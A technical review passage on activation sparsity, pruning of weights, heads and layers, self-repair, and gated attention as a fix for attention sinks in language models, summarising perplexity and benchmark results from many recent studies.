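Some of what small activations contribute is the same on every input. In *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used TEAL, which zeroes the smallest activations entering the weight matrices in attention and MLP blocks. Llama-3-8B's perplexity rose from 6.75 to 6.88 with 25% of these activations zeroed, 8.34 with 50% and 11.62 with 60%. They then gave each sparsified matrix a vector that was the same for every input, and trained only these vectors to bring the sparse model's predictions closer to the original's. This lowered perplexity from 8.34 to 7.83 at 50%, reversing about a third of the increase caused by zeroing, and from 11.62 to 9.63 at 60%, reversing about two fifths.

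A fixed vector cannot carry information about the text, so this part of the damage resembles the loss of infrastructure. Li and Janson draw the same distinction, between losing information and being harmed by the replacement value. Here, a trained constant did less harm than zero. Xu and colleagues trained and tested the vectors on Wikipedia text, so some of the gain could come from fitting that kind of writing. When they trained the vectors on web text instead, perplexity at 50% was 7.95, so the vectors still undid about a quarter of the damage.

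The perplexities that Xu and colleagues report probably overstate how much the idle activations matter in normal use. They applied TEAL to every token in a prompt, including the first ones, whereas the original method skips a small share of the tokens. Altering the first tokens may disrupt the attention sinks that many heads depend on.

### Idle on each input, but rarely on all of them

It is tempting to read "70% of neurons can be skipped" as "70% of neurons are unnecessary". The two differ because the skipped neurons change from one input to the next. Consider a layer of ten neurons that uses only three on each text:

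| Text | Neurons in use | Idle on this text | Idle on every text so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3 | 70% | 70% |
| Second | 1, 4, 5 | 70% | 50% |
| Third | 2, 6, 7 | 70% | 30% |
| Fourth | 3, 4, 8 | 70% | 20% |

Deleting every neuron that was idle on the first text would remove two of the three needed for the second text. After four texts, only neurons 9 and 10 are candidates for deletion, and they might be needed for a fifth.

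How quickly the last column shrinks depends on how idleness is spread over the neurons. Suppose neuron *i* is idle on a share $q_i$ of texts, independently from one text to the next. The expected share of *M* neurons that are idle on all of *n* texts is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i^{\,n}$$

If each neuron is idle on a random 70% of texts, only 2.8% of neurons will be idle on all of ten texts. If a tenth of the neurons are dead and the rest are each idle on a random two thirds of texts, the average on a single text is still 70%, but 11.6% will be idle on all ten, and the share never drops below 10% however many texts are added. If 70% of the neurons are dead and the others are always active, the share stays at 70%. All three networks have the same average on a single text, so telling them apart requires comparing which neurons are idle on different texts.

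The existing comparisons support something like the first two. Liu, Wang and colleagues checked that different texts used different parts of OPT, and they caution that parts left out for one example may be needed for another. They could skip up to 95% of the neurons in models including OPT-66B, yet Voita and colleagues found practically no dead neurons in the second half of that model. BLOOMZ-7B fits the same pattern, since few of its neurons stayed inactive from question to question. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* reports that LLaDA's sets of active neurons differ too much between successive steps of writing the same text to be reused, except perhaps in the earliest layers.

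Few neurons are always active. Xu and colleagues found that, in models whose small activations are set to zero, the share of neurons active at every token falls roughly exponentially as a text gets longer.

There is less evidence on heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on three texts as each grew longer, and the set of quiet heads, meaning those with small outputs, kept changing. Under the same rule for counting a head as quiet, each layer had a similar percentage of quiet heads on all three benchmarks, but they could be different heads on each one. The Llama 2 head that Guo and colleagues studied is idle on Wikipedia text but needed for code, so at least some heads behave like the neurons in the table.

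### When later layers compensate

If switching off a head or neuron doesn't hurt a model's performance, the model may not have needed it, or later layers may have compensated for its absence. This compensation, called self-repair, is the main objection to concluding that the head or neuron has no function. A well-known example is GPT-2 small's backup heads, which matter more once the main heads are switched off.

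Rushing and Nanda measured the effect in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They compared a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later layers, with how far that logit fell when they ablated the head. If a head contributes 1.0 directly and the logit falls by only 0.6, later parts of the model have repaired 40% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, and it sometimes raised the logit above its original value.

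Some of this repair happens without another part taking over the job. Rushing and Nanda found that the final normalization step alone could repair up to 30% of the direct effect. If removing a head's output reduces the final vector's length from 10 to 9, normalization enlarges everything that remains by 11%, which can raise the correct token's logit even though no other part has changed what it does. Ahmad and colleagues' doubts about GPT-2's backup heads support a similar conclusion.

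The objection is also weaker for parts whose output was already close to zero. Such a head usually has almost no direct effect, so later layers have little to compensate for. This answers the objection for dormant heads, and does so conclusively for ReLU neurons at zero. It doesn't answer it for the OLMo-2 heads that wrote updates almost half as long as average, or for the gated neurons that together shift a layer's activations by a third when removed.

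Whether backup heads can compensate for silenced ones also depends on when the heads are scored. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues scored each layer after silencing heads in the layers before it. If a backup head became active in response, its output would grow and the rule would keep it, so their test allows self-repair. The two-pass test on OPT is stricter because it chose which parts to keep while the model was intact, so a backup that was inactive in the first pass could not help in the second. Later layers could still compensate through the parts that remained.

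One could distinguish the two explanations by silencing the quiet heads twice, once with the later layers free to respond and once with the later layers' outputs held at their values from the intact run. If the logits barely change in either case, the heads were idle on that input. If the logits change only when the later layers are held fixed, the heads were contributing something that the rest of the model could replace.

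## Removing weights, heads and layers for good

Pruning deletes parts of a network permanently, so a pruned head is missing for every input. Even so, several well-known studies found that a model can lose half of its weights or many of its layers and still score well. People often cite these studies as evidence that most of a network is unnecessary.

### From translation models to language models

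According to Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, work on pruning attention heads started with two 2019 studies of translation models. Voita, Talbot and colleagues gave every head a trainable gate and penalized open gates. In an English–Russian model, closing the gates on 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by only 0.15 points. They concluded that most of the heads' contribution to translation came from a few specialized ones. Michel, Levy and Neubig ranked the heads of finished models by an importance score and removed the lowest-ranked ones without retraining. Some layers still worked with a single head, which suggested to them that many heads are redundant after training.

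The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin presented the same year, concerns individual weights. They trained small image classifiers, deleted the smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial random values, and trained again. Networks with a tenth to a fifth of the weights could match the full network's accuracy. Frankle and Carbin concluded that a large network contains a small one that could have learned the task alone. But they had to train the large network to find the small one, so the deleted weights may have been useful during training.

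Repeatedly retraining a large language model takes a lot of compute, so later methods prune a trained model in a single pass. SparseGPT (2023) deletes individual weights and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate, while Wanda (2024) leaves the remaining weights unchanged. Both could set about half of a large model's weights to zero with little increase in perplexity, which suggested that many weights are redundant. Gromov and colleagues removed consecutive deep layers and then briefly retrained the model. In some models they could remove up to half of the layers before question-answering accuracy collapsed, and they suggested that training may not make good use of the deeper layers.

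### Choosing which weights to delete

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, describe the common aim of SparseGPT and Wanda, which is to keep each layer's output close to the original:

$$\min_{\lVert \hat W\rVert_0\le S}\ \lVert (W-\hat W)X\rVert_F^2$$

Here *W* is the original weight matrix, $\hat W$ is a pruned version with at most *S* nonzero weights, and *X* holds the layer's inputs on a small sample of text, called calibration data. Wanda finds an approximate solution by giving each weight a score:

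$$\text{score}_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

The second factor is the norm of input *j*, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all calibration tokens. If input 2 takes the values 6 and 8 on two tokens, its norm is 10. Here is an invented matrix with four inputs and two outputs:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the input | 1 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
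| Weights for output A | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Scores for output A | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Weights for output B | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Scores for output B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

Wanda deletes the lowest-scoring weights within each output. If it deletes half the weights, output A keeps −0.2 and 0.5, and output B keeps −0.8 and 0.6. Pruning by size alone would have kept 0.9 instead of −0.2 for output A, even though −0.2 multiplies an input ten times as large.

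Wanda's score measures how much a weight adds to an output, but not what the addition is for. A super weight would score very highly because it multiplies an unusually large activation, so Wanda tends to keep this kind of infrastructure.

Removing whole units is coarser than removing individual weights. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) describes a structured version of Wanda that adds up the sizes of the weights in each column before multiplying by the input norm. In the example, the four columns score 1.7, 2.5, 1.2 and 3.5. Deleting the two lowest removes inputs 1 and 3 from both outputs, so each output loses its second most important weight and keeps a less important one. Removing 50% of weights is therefore not comparable to removing 50% of heads. A model can lose half of its individual weights while every head still works in some form.

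### Choosing which layers to delete

ShortGPT, a layer-pruning method, scores each layer by how much it turns the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{BI}_i = 1-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_i^\top x_{i+1}}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_{i+1}\rVert}\right]$$

ShortGPT removes the layers with the lowest block influence (BI). A layer's BI is one minus the cosine of the angle between $x_i$, a token's vector before layer *i*, and $x_{i+1}$, its vector after the layer, with the cosine averaged over many tokens. A layer that leaves the direction unchanged has a BI of zero.

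The score depends on the length of the incoming vector as well as on the layer's update. Adding (4, −3) to (3, 4) turns the vector by 45 degrees, for a score of 0.29. Adding the same update to (30, 40) turns it by less than 6 degrees, for a score of 0.005. Sok and colleagues note that updates tend to shrink relative to the residual stream with depth. Deep layers can therefore get low scores even if their updates are no smaller than those of earlier layers.

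A layer that makes only a small turn can still do something the model needs. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed low-scoring layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They excluded the first token when scoring the layers because it acts as an attention sink. Removing two of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers cut its accuracy on function calls (structured requests to run a piece of software) from 54% to zero, and its score on grade-school maths problems by 93%. None of the four models kept more than 7% of its original score on either skill.

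Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell from 32% to about 24%. That is 76% of its original score, but no better than guessing.

### Removing the heads with the strongest sinks

If heads with strong attention sinks do nothing, they should be the safest heads to remove. To test this, Sok and colleagues first removed one head at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured accuracy on MMLU. Removing a head that gave the first token most of its attention hardly changed accuracy, while removing some of the others caused clear drops. The drops were largest in Gemma-3-4B, which has only 272 heads.

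This pattern held best in the deeper layers. In the early layers of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, removing heads with weak sinks also did little harm, and in Llama's early layers, removing heads with strong sinks sometimes lowered accuracy. Removing one head at a time also can't show whether that head was idle or other heads made up for its loss.

Next, Sok and colleagues removed many heads at once, starting with those that gave the first token the most attention. They left the first and last layers intact and did not retrain or rescale anything. The table shows average accuracy over eight multiple-choice benchmarks and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

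| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0% | 64.8% | 10.2 |
| | 12.5% | 64.1% | 11.3 |
| | 25% | 62.4% | 16.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 67.3% | 7.7 |
| | 12.5% | 66.9% | 11.2 |
| | 25% | 63.1% | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 64.9% | 17.3 |
| | 12.5% | 64.3% | 19.9 |
| | 25% | 60.2% | 34.9 |

Removing an eighth of the heads lowered average accuracy by less than one point in all three models. With 25% removed, Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy fell from 65.3% to 52.4%, but its average accuracy fell less because its scores on easier benchmarks barely changed. Its perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6, which means its loss increased by almost 1.0 nat per token.

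Sok and colleagues do not define the pruning ratio for heads, but it cannot be a share of parameters. All of Llama-3.1-8B's attention matrices contain 16.7% of its parameters, so removing heads could never remove 25%. A quarter of the heads contains 3% to 4% of the parameters. When the study removes whole layers, 25% means eight of Llama's 32 layers, which contain 21.7% of the parameters. Removing the eight layers with the highest average attention to the first token lowered accuracy to 39.0%, compared with about 34% for guessing, and raised perplexity to about 2,000.

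These results suggest that attention to the first token is a useful but incomplete guide to which heads a model can do without. Most of Llama-3.1-8B's heads have a sink, yet removing the quarter with the strongest sinks does noticeable harm, as one would expect if most heads have reduced output rather than none. The best choice of heads also depends on how damage is measured. Removing a quarter of Llama's heads with Structured Wanda instead gave a much lower perplexity (10.8) but also a lower average accuracy (57.2%). Sok and colleagues did not compare their rule with removing heads at random, so it is unclear how much of the model's resilience comes from the rule.

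### Heads that one test set does not need

A search tuned to one kind of text can remove far more heads. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, gave each head of GPT-2 XL an on-off gate and left the weights unchanged. They trained the gates on Wikipedia text, with a penalty for open gates and another for any increase in the model's loss. The search switched off 729 of 1,200 heads (61%), and perplexity on other Wikipedia text improved from 10.1 to 9.2. Switching off 729 heads at random raised perplexity to 147.

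By this test, most heads in GPT-2 XL look unnecessary or even harmful. But the pruned model lost much of its ability to recite its training data. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro collected 5,590 sequences that the original model could continue verbatim for 16 tokens, and the pruned model could continue only 315 of them. On these sequences, the gap between the logits of the model's top two choices halved, from 7.7 to 3.9. On other text, it fell only from 2.0 to 1.8.

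The removed heads were therefore contributing to predictions that the Wikipedia test did not measure. When the researchers trained the gates on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the search removed a different set of heads, 558 in total. Part of the perplexity gain on Wikipedia may also come from adapting the model to Wikipedia's writing style, because choosing which of 1,200 heads to keep is a form of training.

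### Damage that short benchmarks miss

Most benchmarks in pruning studies are multiple-choice, but pruning usually reduces accuracy more on longer tasks. When Sok and colleagues removed an eighth of Qwen3-4B's heads, its average multiple-choice accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, while its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 86.1% to 31.7%. On the same problems, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 26.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 49.1% to 44.5%.

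Pruning can lower accuracy much more on hard problems than on GSM8K. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), pruning lowered a reasoning model's score by 1.9 points on GSM8K and by 14.0 points on AIME, a competition exam. The model's reasoning on GSM8K also grew from an average of 386 tokens to 799. According to *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025), heavy pruning can make a reasoning model write so much more that it takes longer to answer.

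Nguyen and colleagues found that many of these pruned models can still reason but fail to stop. They gave pruned versions of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model maths problems that the original could solve. When the share of deleted weights rose from 50% to 60%, the share of attempts that never finished rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. At 60%, about 41% of the unfinished attempts already contained the right answer, which typically appeared 13% of the way through.

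The researchers also had the pruned model read the original model's working. At the point where the original had stopped, the pruned model gave the stop marker a probability above 0.9 with 60% of its weights deleted, but only about 0.04 with 70% deleted. Heavier pruning therefore does damage the ability to recognize a stopping point.

*The Benchmark Illusion* describes a similar effect on factual questions. Deleting half of Qwen3-8B's weights with Wanda lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili. Sometimes the pruned model could still pick the right answer from a list but no longer produced it without one. In those cases, the answer's first token typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions, so a small shift in the scores had been enough to change the answer.

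The evidence is mixed on whether pruning erases rare facts first. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested several compressed models on PopQA, which groups factual questions by how well known their subjects are. Among the questions Llama-3.1-8B had previously answered correctly, it missed 19% of the obscure ones after ShortGPT removed 5% of its layers, compared with 38% to 40% of those about better-known subjects. Some of the obscure questions may be easy to guess, which would make knowledge of them look more durable than it is. On a second set of questions, Head-to-Tail, neither rare nor well-known facts were consistently lost first. Knowledge does seem to suffer before perplexity does. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) cites a benchmark on which performance on knowledge-heavy tasks declined with only 25% to 30% of the weights deleted, while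 perplexity barely changed.

Tests on longer documents also show losses. Removing an eighth of the heads lowered Gemma-3-4B's score for summarizing government reports from 0.27 to 0.14, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.30 to 0.24. Llama's score for answering questions about scientific papers did not change. Sok and colleagues limited inputs to 4,096 tokens, so these results do not cover very long documents.

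Pruning can also make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that mildly or moderately compressed models typically had a confidence of 0.4 to 0.6 in answers that compression had made wrong. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports that the gap between confidence and accuracy grew in Mistral and Llama as researchers removed more attention layers. Rescaling the confidence scores only partly fixes this. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) notes that if pruning has removed the differences between plausible answers, rescaling can't restore them.

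Pruning can make a model's safety behaviour worse or better. The four small models that Dhoka and colleagues pruned refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe requests before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterwards. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) cites earlier evidence that deleting as little as 3% of the parameters can compromise safety, and found that protecting the parts involved in refusals led to more refusals at the same level of pruning. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) instead deleted weights to suppress unsafe answers, and refusals on a set of harmful prompts rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. The effect therefore depends on which weights are removed, and the overall pruning percentage doesn't predict it.

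### How far pruning can go

Without retraining, models with 4 to 9 billion parameters can lose about half of their individual weights or an eighth of their heads and still do well on ordinary English text or multiple-choice tests. Whole layers are harder to remove. Removing four of the 34 layers from Gemma-3-4B lowered its average accuracy from 64.8% to 58.9% with the best rule Sok and colleagues tried for choosing layers, and to 45.6% with ShortGPT. In *GPTailor* (2025), removing about a quarter of Llama-3-8B with ShortGPT lowered its benchmark average from 57.7 to 38.1.

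Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of removing neurons, both before and after retraining the pruned model, in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*. They used versions of Qwen2.5 specialized in maths or code and ranked each layer's neurons by how much more active they were on the model's speciality than on conversation and reading comprehension. They deleted the lowest-ranked neurons and then retrained the model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the existing weights fixed. The table shows accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter models.

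| Neurons removed | Maths, pruned | Maths, retrained | Code, pruned | Code, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.5% | – | 85.4% | – |
| 10% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| 20% | 85.7% | 88.3% | 65.9% | 78.1% |
| 35% | 57.9% | 73.8% | 43.3% | 68.3% |

Retraining helped most after heavy pruning but did not fully restore the original scores. The smaller 1.5-billion-parameter versions lost more than the larger ones once at least 15% of the neurons were gone. The choice of neurons matters more than the number removed. Deleting the 10% most specific to the task destroyed performance, while deleting the 10% least specific lowered the maths model's score by about two points.

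Dhoka and colleagues retrained their small models after removing 12.5% to 25% of the layers. They measured each of six skills as a percentage of the original model's score, capped at 100%. The average reached 62% to 82% after one million tokens of retraining, and 65% to 86% after 4.48 million. Maths recovered much more slowly, reaching only 29% to 58% after the longer retraining. These figures may be optimistic because the training data closely resembled the tests. But the retraining was also very short by the standards of language models, so longer retraining might recover more.

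### What a pruning result can establish

If a pruned model still passes a test, it needs at most the remaining parts to pass that test. This is only an upper bound, because a better search might have removed more. GPT-2 XL needs at most 471 of its 1,200 heads to match its original perplexity on Wikipedia text, and at most 642 to match its original performance on LAMBADA. Neither number is an upper bound on the heads it needs to do both, or to recite memorized text.

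Pruning can't distinguish infrastructure from redundancy. Suppose ten heads each find the correct answer to a question, and the model needs only one of them. Pruning could remove nine without changing the answer, which would suggest that those nine do nothing, although all ten were doing task computation. Conversely, a part that always writes the same constant is infrastructure, but it would survive pruning if removing it broke the model. The share of a network that researchers can prune is therefore not an estimate of its infrastructure, and could be higher or lower.

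Restoring a deleted part's average output, as mean ablation does, would help identify infrastructure, because an average can make up only for a lost constant. FLAP, a structured pruning method, restores this average. Sok and colleagues left out any such correction so that their results would reflect only the choice of heads. Some of the perplexity increase in Llama-3.1-8B could therefore come from losing constant outputs, which are especially likely to come from heads that attend mostly to the first token.

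Recovery after retraining shows that the remaining parts can learn a function, but it doesn't show that the removed parts were idle. In *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026), researchers identified neurons that a model's safety behaviour depended on and gradually removed them during fine-tuning. Other parts of the model learned to produce that behaviour, and the resulting models were much harder to compromise by pruning. Retraining can also teach new skills. Some of Dhoka and colleagues' retrained Llama models produced valid structured output about twice as often as the original, so a restored score doesn't always mean the old mechanism has returned.

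Recovery without changing the weights is better evidence that the ability survived pruning. Nguyen and colleagues added a fixed vector to the residual stream of their pruned reasoning models, which made the models finish more often and answer more accurately. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, one example in the prompt reduced the Swahili gap between the original and pruned models from 23.5 points to 5.5. A fixed vector or one example cannot supply the answers to hundreds of questions, so the remaining weights must still have contained most of what the models needed to answer them.

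## Training models that have a built-in off switch

Training a model whose heads have another way to do nothing tests the no-op account more directly than ablating or pruning a trained model. If heads attend to sinks only because softmax leaves them no alternative, sinks should not form in such a model. Researchers have run this experiment on models with up to 15 billion parameters, and several recent models use the designs they tested.

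### Ways to let a head do nothing

The smallest change adds 1 to the softmax denominator. If $x_j$ is the score for token *j*, its weight becomes

$$A_j=\frac{e^{x_j}}{1+\sum_k e^{x_k}}$$

The weights now sum to less than one. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) treats the missing share as attention to a null state whose value is zero. If every score in a 1,000-token text is about −11.5, the real tokens together get 1% of the attention.

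OpenAI's GPT-OSS models replace the 1 with $e^s$, where *s* is a learned number for each head. Fu and colleagues show that the total weight on real tokens is then

$$\sum_j A_j=\sigma\Big(\log\sum_k e^{x_k}-s\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Because *s* is the same for every input, a head can only turn itself down by lowering its scores for all tokens. The same queries and keys therefore have to set both the total attention and how it divides among the tokens. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) argues that using the same *s* for every input limits how well a head can adapt to the context, although the total still varies with the input because the scores do. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a related design that gives each head a learned extra key and value. Models trained this way developed neither sinks nor massive activations.

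Sigmoid attention drops the denominator and sets each weight to $\sigma(x_j)$. All the weights can be close to zero, but nothing limits their sum. For example, if 1,000 tokens each have a score of zero, the weights sum to 500. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, note that sinks disappear under sigmoid attention, and they link its unstable training to very large initial outputs.

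An output gate keeps the softmax and scales the head's result:

$$o_t=\sigma(W_g x_t)\odot\sum_j A_{tj}v_j$$

Here $x_t$ is the normalized vector of the current token and $W_g$ is a learned matrix. A headwise gate is one number per head, and an elementwise gate is one number for each entry of the head's output. In Llama-3.1-8B, headwise gates would add about 4 million parameters (0.05%) and elementwise gates about 537 million (6.7%). A closed gate silences a head but doesn't save its computation, because the model has already computed the scores and loaded the keys and values (*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, 2026).

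Registers are extra tokens with learned embeddings and no content, used mainly in vision transformers. Each head's attention weights still have to sum to one, but registers provide a dedicated place for surplus attention.

### Gated attention in a 15-billion-parameter model

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 30 model variants. Most were mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active per token, trained on 400 billion tokens each. With an elementwise output gate, the first token received 4.8% of all attention, rather than the 46.7% it received in the ordinary model. Average perplexity on held-out text fell from 6.03 to 5.76, and accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.8% on MMLU and from 52.9% to 55.3% on GSM8K.

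The elementwise gate added 201 million parameters, or 1.3%, but the extra parameters don't explain the improvement. Using the same number of parameters for more query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.95. A headwise gate added 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity to 5.79, with 7.3% of attention on the first token. Gating increased running time by less than 2%.

### Which gates remove sinks

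Some of the variants left the sinks largely in place, and these help to show what the sinks were for.

| Change to the attention heads | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Elementwise gate | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| Headwise gate | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Elementwise gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| Elementwise gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
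| Gate that ignores the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Elementwise gate that stays above 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The gate that stays above 0.5 is the cleanest comparison. It has the same form as the successful elementwise gate, but it can reduce a head's output by at most half. The first token kept nearly all of its attention under this gate, so the elementwise gate removes the sink because it can close.

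Sun and colleagues found much the same pattern when they added gates to their 7-billion-parameter model and trained each version on 100 billion tokens. Without a gate, 46.0% of heads had a sink.

| What the gate depends on | One gate per entry | One gate per head | One gate for all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current token's vector | 4.5% | 6.4% | 31.2% |
| Nothing (a learned constant) | 42.2% | 41.3% | 44.3% |

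Gates that depended only on the token's position left 41.1% of heads with a sink, and gates that depended only on the token's original embedding left 31.1%. Perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 throughout. A gate can therefore replace a sink only if it acts on each head separately and responds to the context.

Constant gates barely reduced the share of sink heads, so most of these heads probably do something useful on some inputs. A constant gate is enough to shut off a head that never contributes anything, and if most sink heads were of that kind, constant gates could have replaced most sinks. The inference isn't certain, because training could still have silenced a useless head with a sink instead of its gate.

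Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, examined how the gate affects training. Every later token that attends to the first token contributes to the gradient on its value vector:

$$\nabla_{v_1}\mathcal L=\sum_t a_{t1}\,\Gamma_t\,\delta_t$$

Here $a_{t1}$ is token *t*'s attention to the first token, $\delta_t$ is the gradient arriving at the gated output, and $\Gamma_t$ is a diagonal matrix of gate values. Without a gate, $\Gamma_t$ is the identity matrix and the contributions accumulate. In a model with the Pythia-410M design, the first token's value gradient was 25 times the average for other tokens. With gates, the ratio was under 6, and the largest activation fell from 320 to 67. Earlier work suggests that this concentrated gradient produces the massive activation. The gate shrinks the gradient even when attention to the first token stays the same, which may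 be why several gates in the first table reduced activations much more than they reduced sinks.

Attention Residuals, a design from the developers of the Kimi models, replaces the plain sum in the residual stream with a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs, using weights from a second softmax. When Luo and colleagues converted Llama-3.2-1B to this design, its sinks grew stronger and its activations more extreme, apparently because a second set of weights that must sum to one created a second need for a way to do nothing. They then added 1 to the denominator of both softmaxes and gave less weight to layers whose heads were mostly silent, which lowered the largest activation by 82% on average across three models.

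### Removing sinks without spikes, and spikes without sinks

Sinks and massive activations usually occur together, but Sun and colleagues suppressed each without suppressing the other. Adding an extra RMSNorm at the end of every block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. The share of sink heads barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%, and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. Excluding the first 1,024 positions from the training loss removed most of the sinks without raising perplexity, but the largest activation grew tenfold, to 38,470.

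A model without a gate depends on its massive activations. In a 2026 study, Qiu and colleagues capped the residual stream's entries while training models with 2 billion parameters. Training a model without a gate failed with a cap of 100, but a gated model trained successfully with a cap of 10, and its loss rose by only 0.003. We would expect this if massive activations mainly serve to build an off switch, because the gated model already has one.

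### What the workaround costs

If a sink is a workaround for a missing gate, the improvement from adding a gate should give some idea of how much performance a model loses by using the workaround. The table shows the effect of elementwise gates in several training runs.

| Model | Training tokens | Perplexity without gate | Perplexity with gate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15B mixture of experts | 400 billion | 6.03 | 5.76 | Qiu and colleagues (2025) |
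| 1.7B, 48 layers | 1 trillion | 7.36 | 7.10 | Qiu and colleagues (2025) |
| 1.7B, 28 layers | 3.5 trillion | 6.18 | 6.13 | Qiu and colleagues (2025) |
| 2B | 120 billion | 7.13 | 7.08 | Qiu and colleagues (2026) |
| 7B | 100 billion | 10.1 | 10.0 | Sun and colleagues |

The reductions range from 0.7% to 4.4%, but much of this improvement is unrelated to sinks. In the 15-billion-parameter model, the gate that stays above 0.5 gave nearly half of the full improvement without removing the sinks. Applying RMSNorm to each head's output gave about two thirds of it, with a perplexity of 5.85, even though it scales small outputs up to full length and so makes it harder for a head to output almost nothing.

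The 2025 gating study attributes this part of the gain to non-linearity. A head's value and output matrices normally act one after the other, which makes them equivalent to a single, less flexible matrix. Putting a gate or a normalization step between them removes that limitation. The sinks can plausibly account for only the difference in perplexity between a gate that can close (5.76) and one that can't (5.90). That difference is 2.4%, and even this may include other benefits of a gate that closes.

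The sinks seem to hurt performance more when developers extend a model to longer texts. The researchers first trained the 3.5-trillion-token models further on texts of 32,000 tokens. At that length, the gated and ungated models scored almost the same on RULER, a long-context benchmark (79.8 and 79.5). The researchers then stretched the position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens without further training. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated model 31.7. The researchers suspect that sinks adapt poorly to a changed position encoding, but they have no rigorous explanation.

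Gates also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, the ordinary 48-layer model failed to train on a trillion tokens, while the gated version reached its best perplexity, 7.08. This advantage may come from removing massive activations rather than sinks. Sun and colleagues found that extra normalization suppresses massive activations but keeps sinks, and in a shorter run this normalization also stabilized training at the high learning rate.

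### When sinks persist or change form

Fesser and colleagues trained a large vision transformer for 50 epochs with and without output gates. With the gates, no-op sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80, making the total about eleven times as high. ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, from 60.2% to 61.0%.

Fesser and colleagues then gave the model a separate route for shared information. In each layer, the model computes one weighted average over all patches and adds it to every patch through a gate, while a training penalty discourages attention from also carrying shared information. Combined with output gates, this reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53 per image and gave the best results on two image-segmentation tests. Without output gates, the new route cut broadcast sinks further, to 0.04 per image, but accuracy on ImageNet dropped to 54.9%, so fewer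 sinks do not reliably mean a better model.

In a version of DINOv2-G with registers, the sinks remained, but most of their attention moved from the image patches to the registers. Most registers had short value vectors and served as no-op sinks, while a smaller group broadcast a shared update.

It is unclear whether gates increase broadcasting in language models too. The gating studies mostly measured attention to the first token, so they would have missed a broadcast sink that formed at a period or newline later in the text.

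A September 2026 comparison, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, did not reproduce the drop in first-token attention. In models with about a million parameters, an elementwise gate halved the largest activation, from 75 to 36, but attention to the first token fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%. That change could be chance, since first-token attention ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across three training runs of the ungated model. The gates had also barely learned to close. Their average value was 0.69 after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.12 in the 15-billion-parameter model. These results are weak evidence about large models, but they show that adding a gate is not enough if the model doesn't learn to close it during training.

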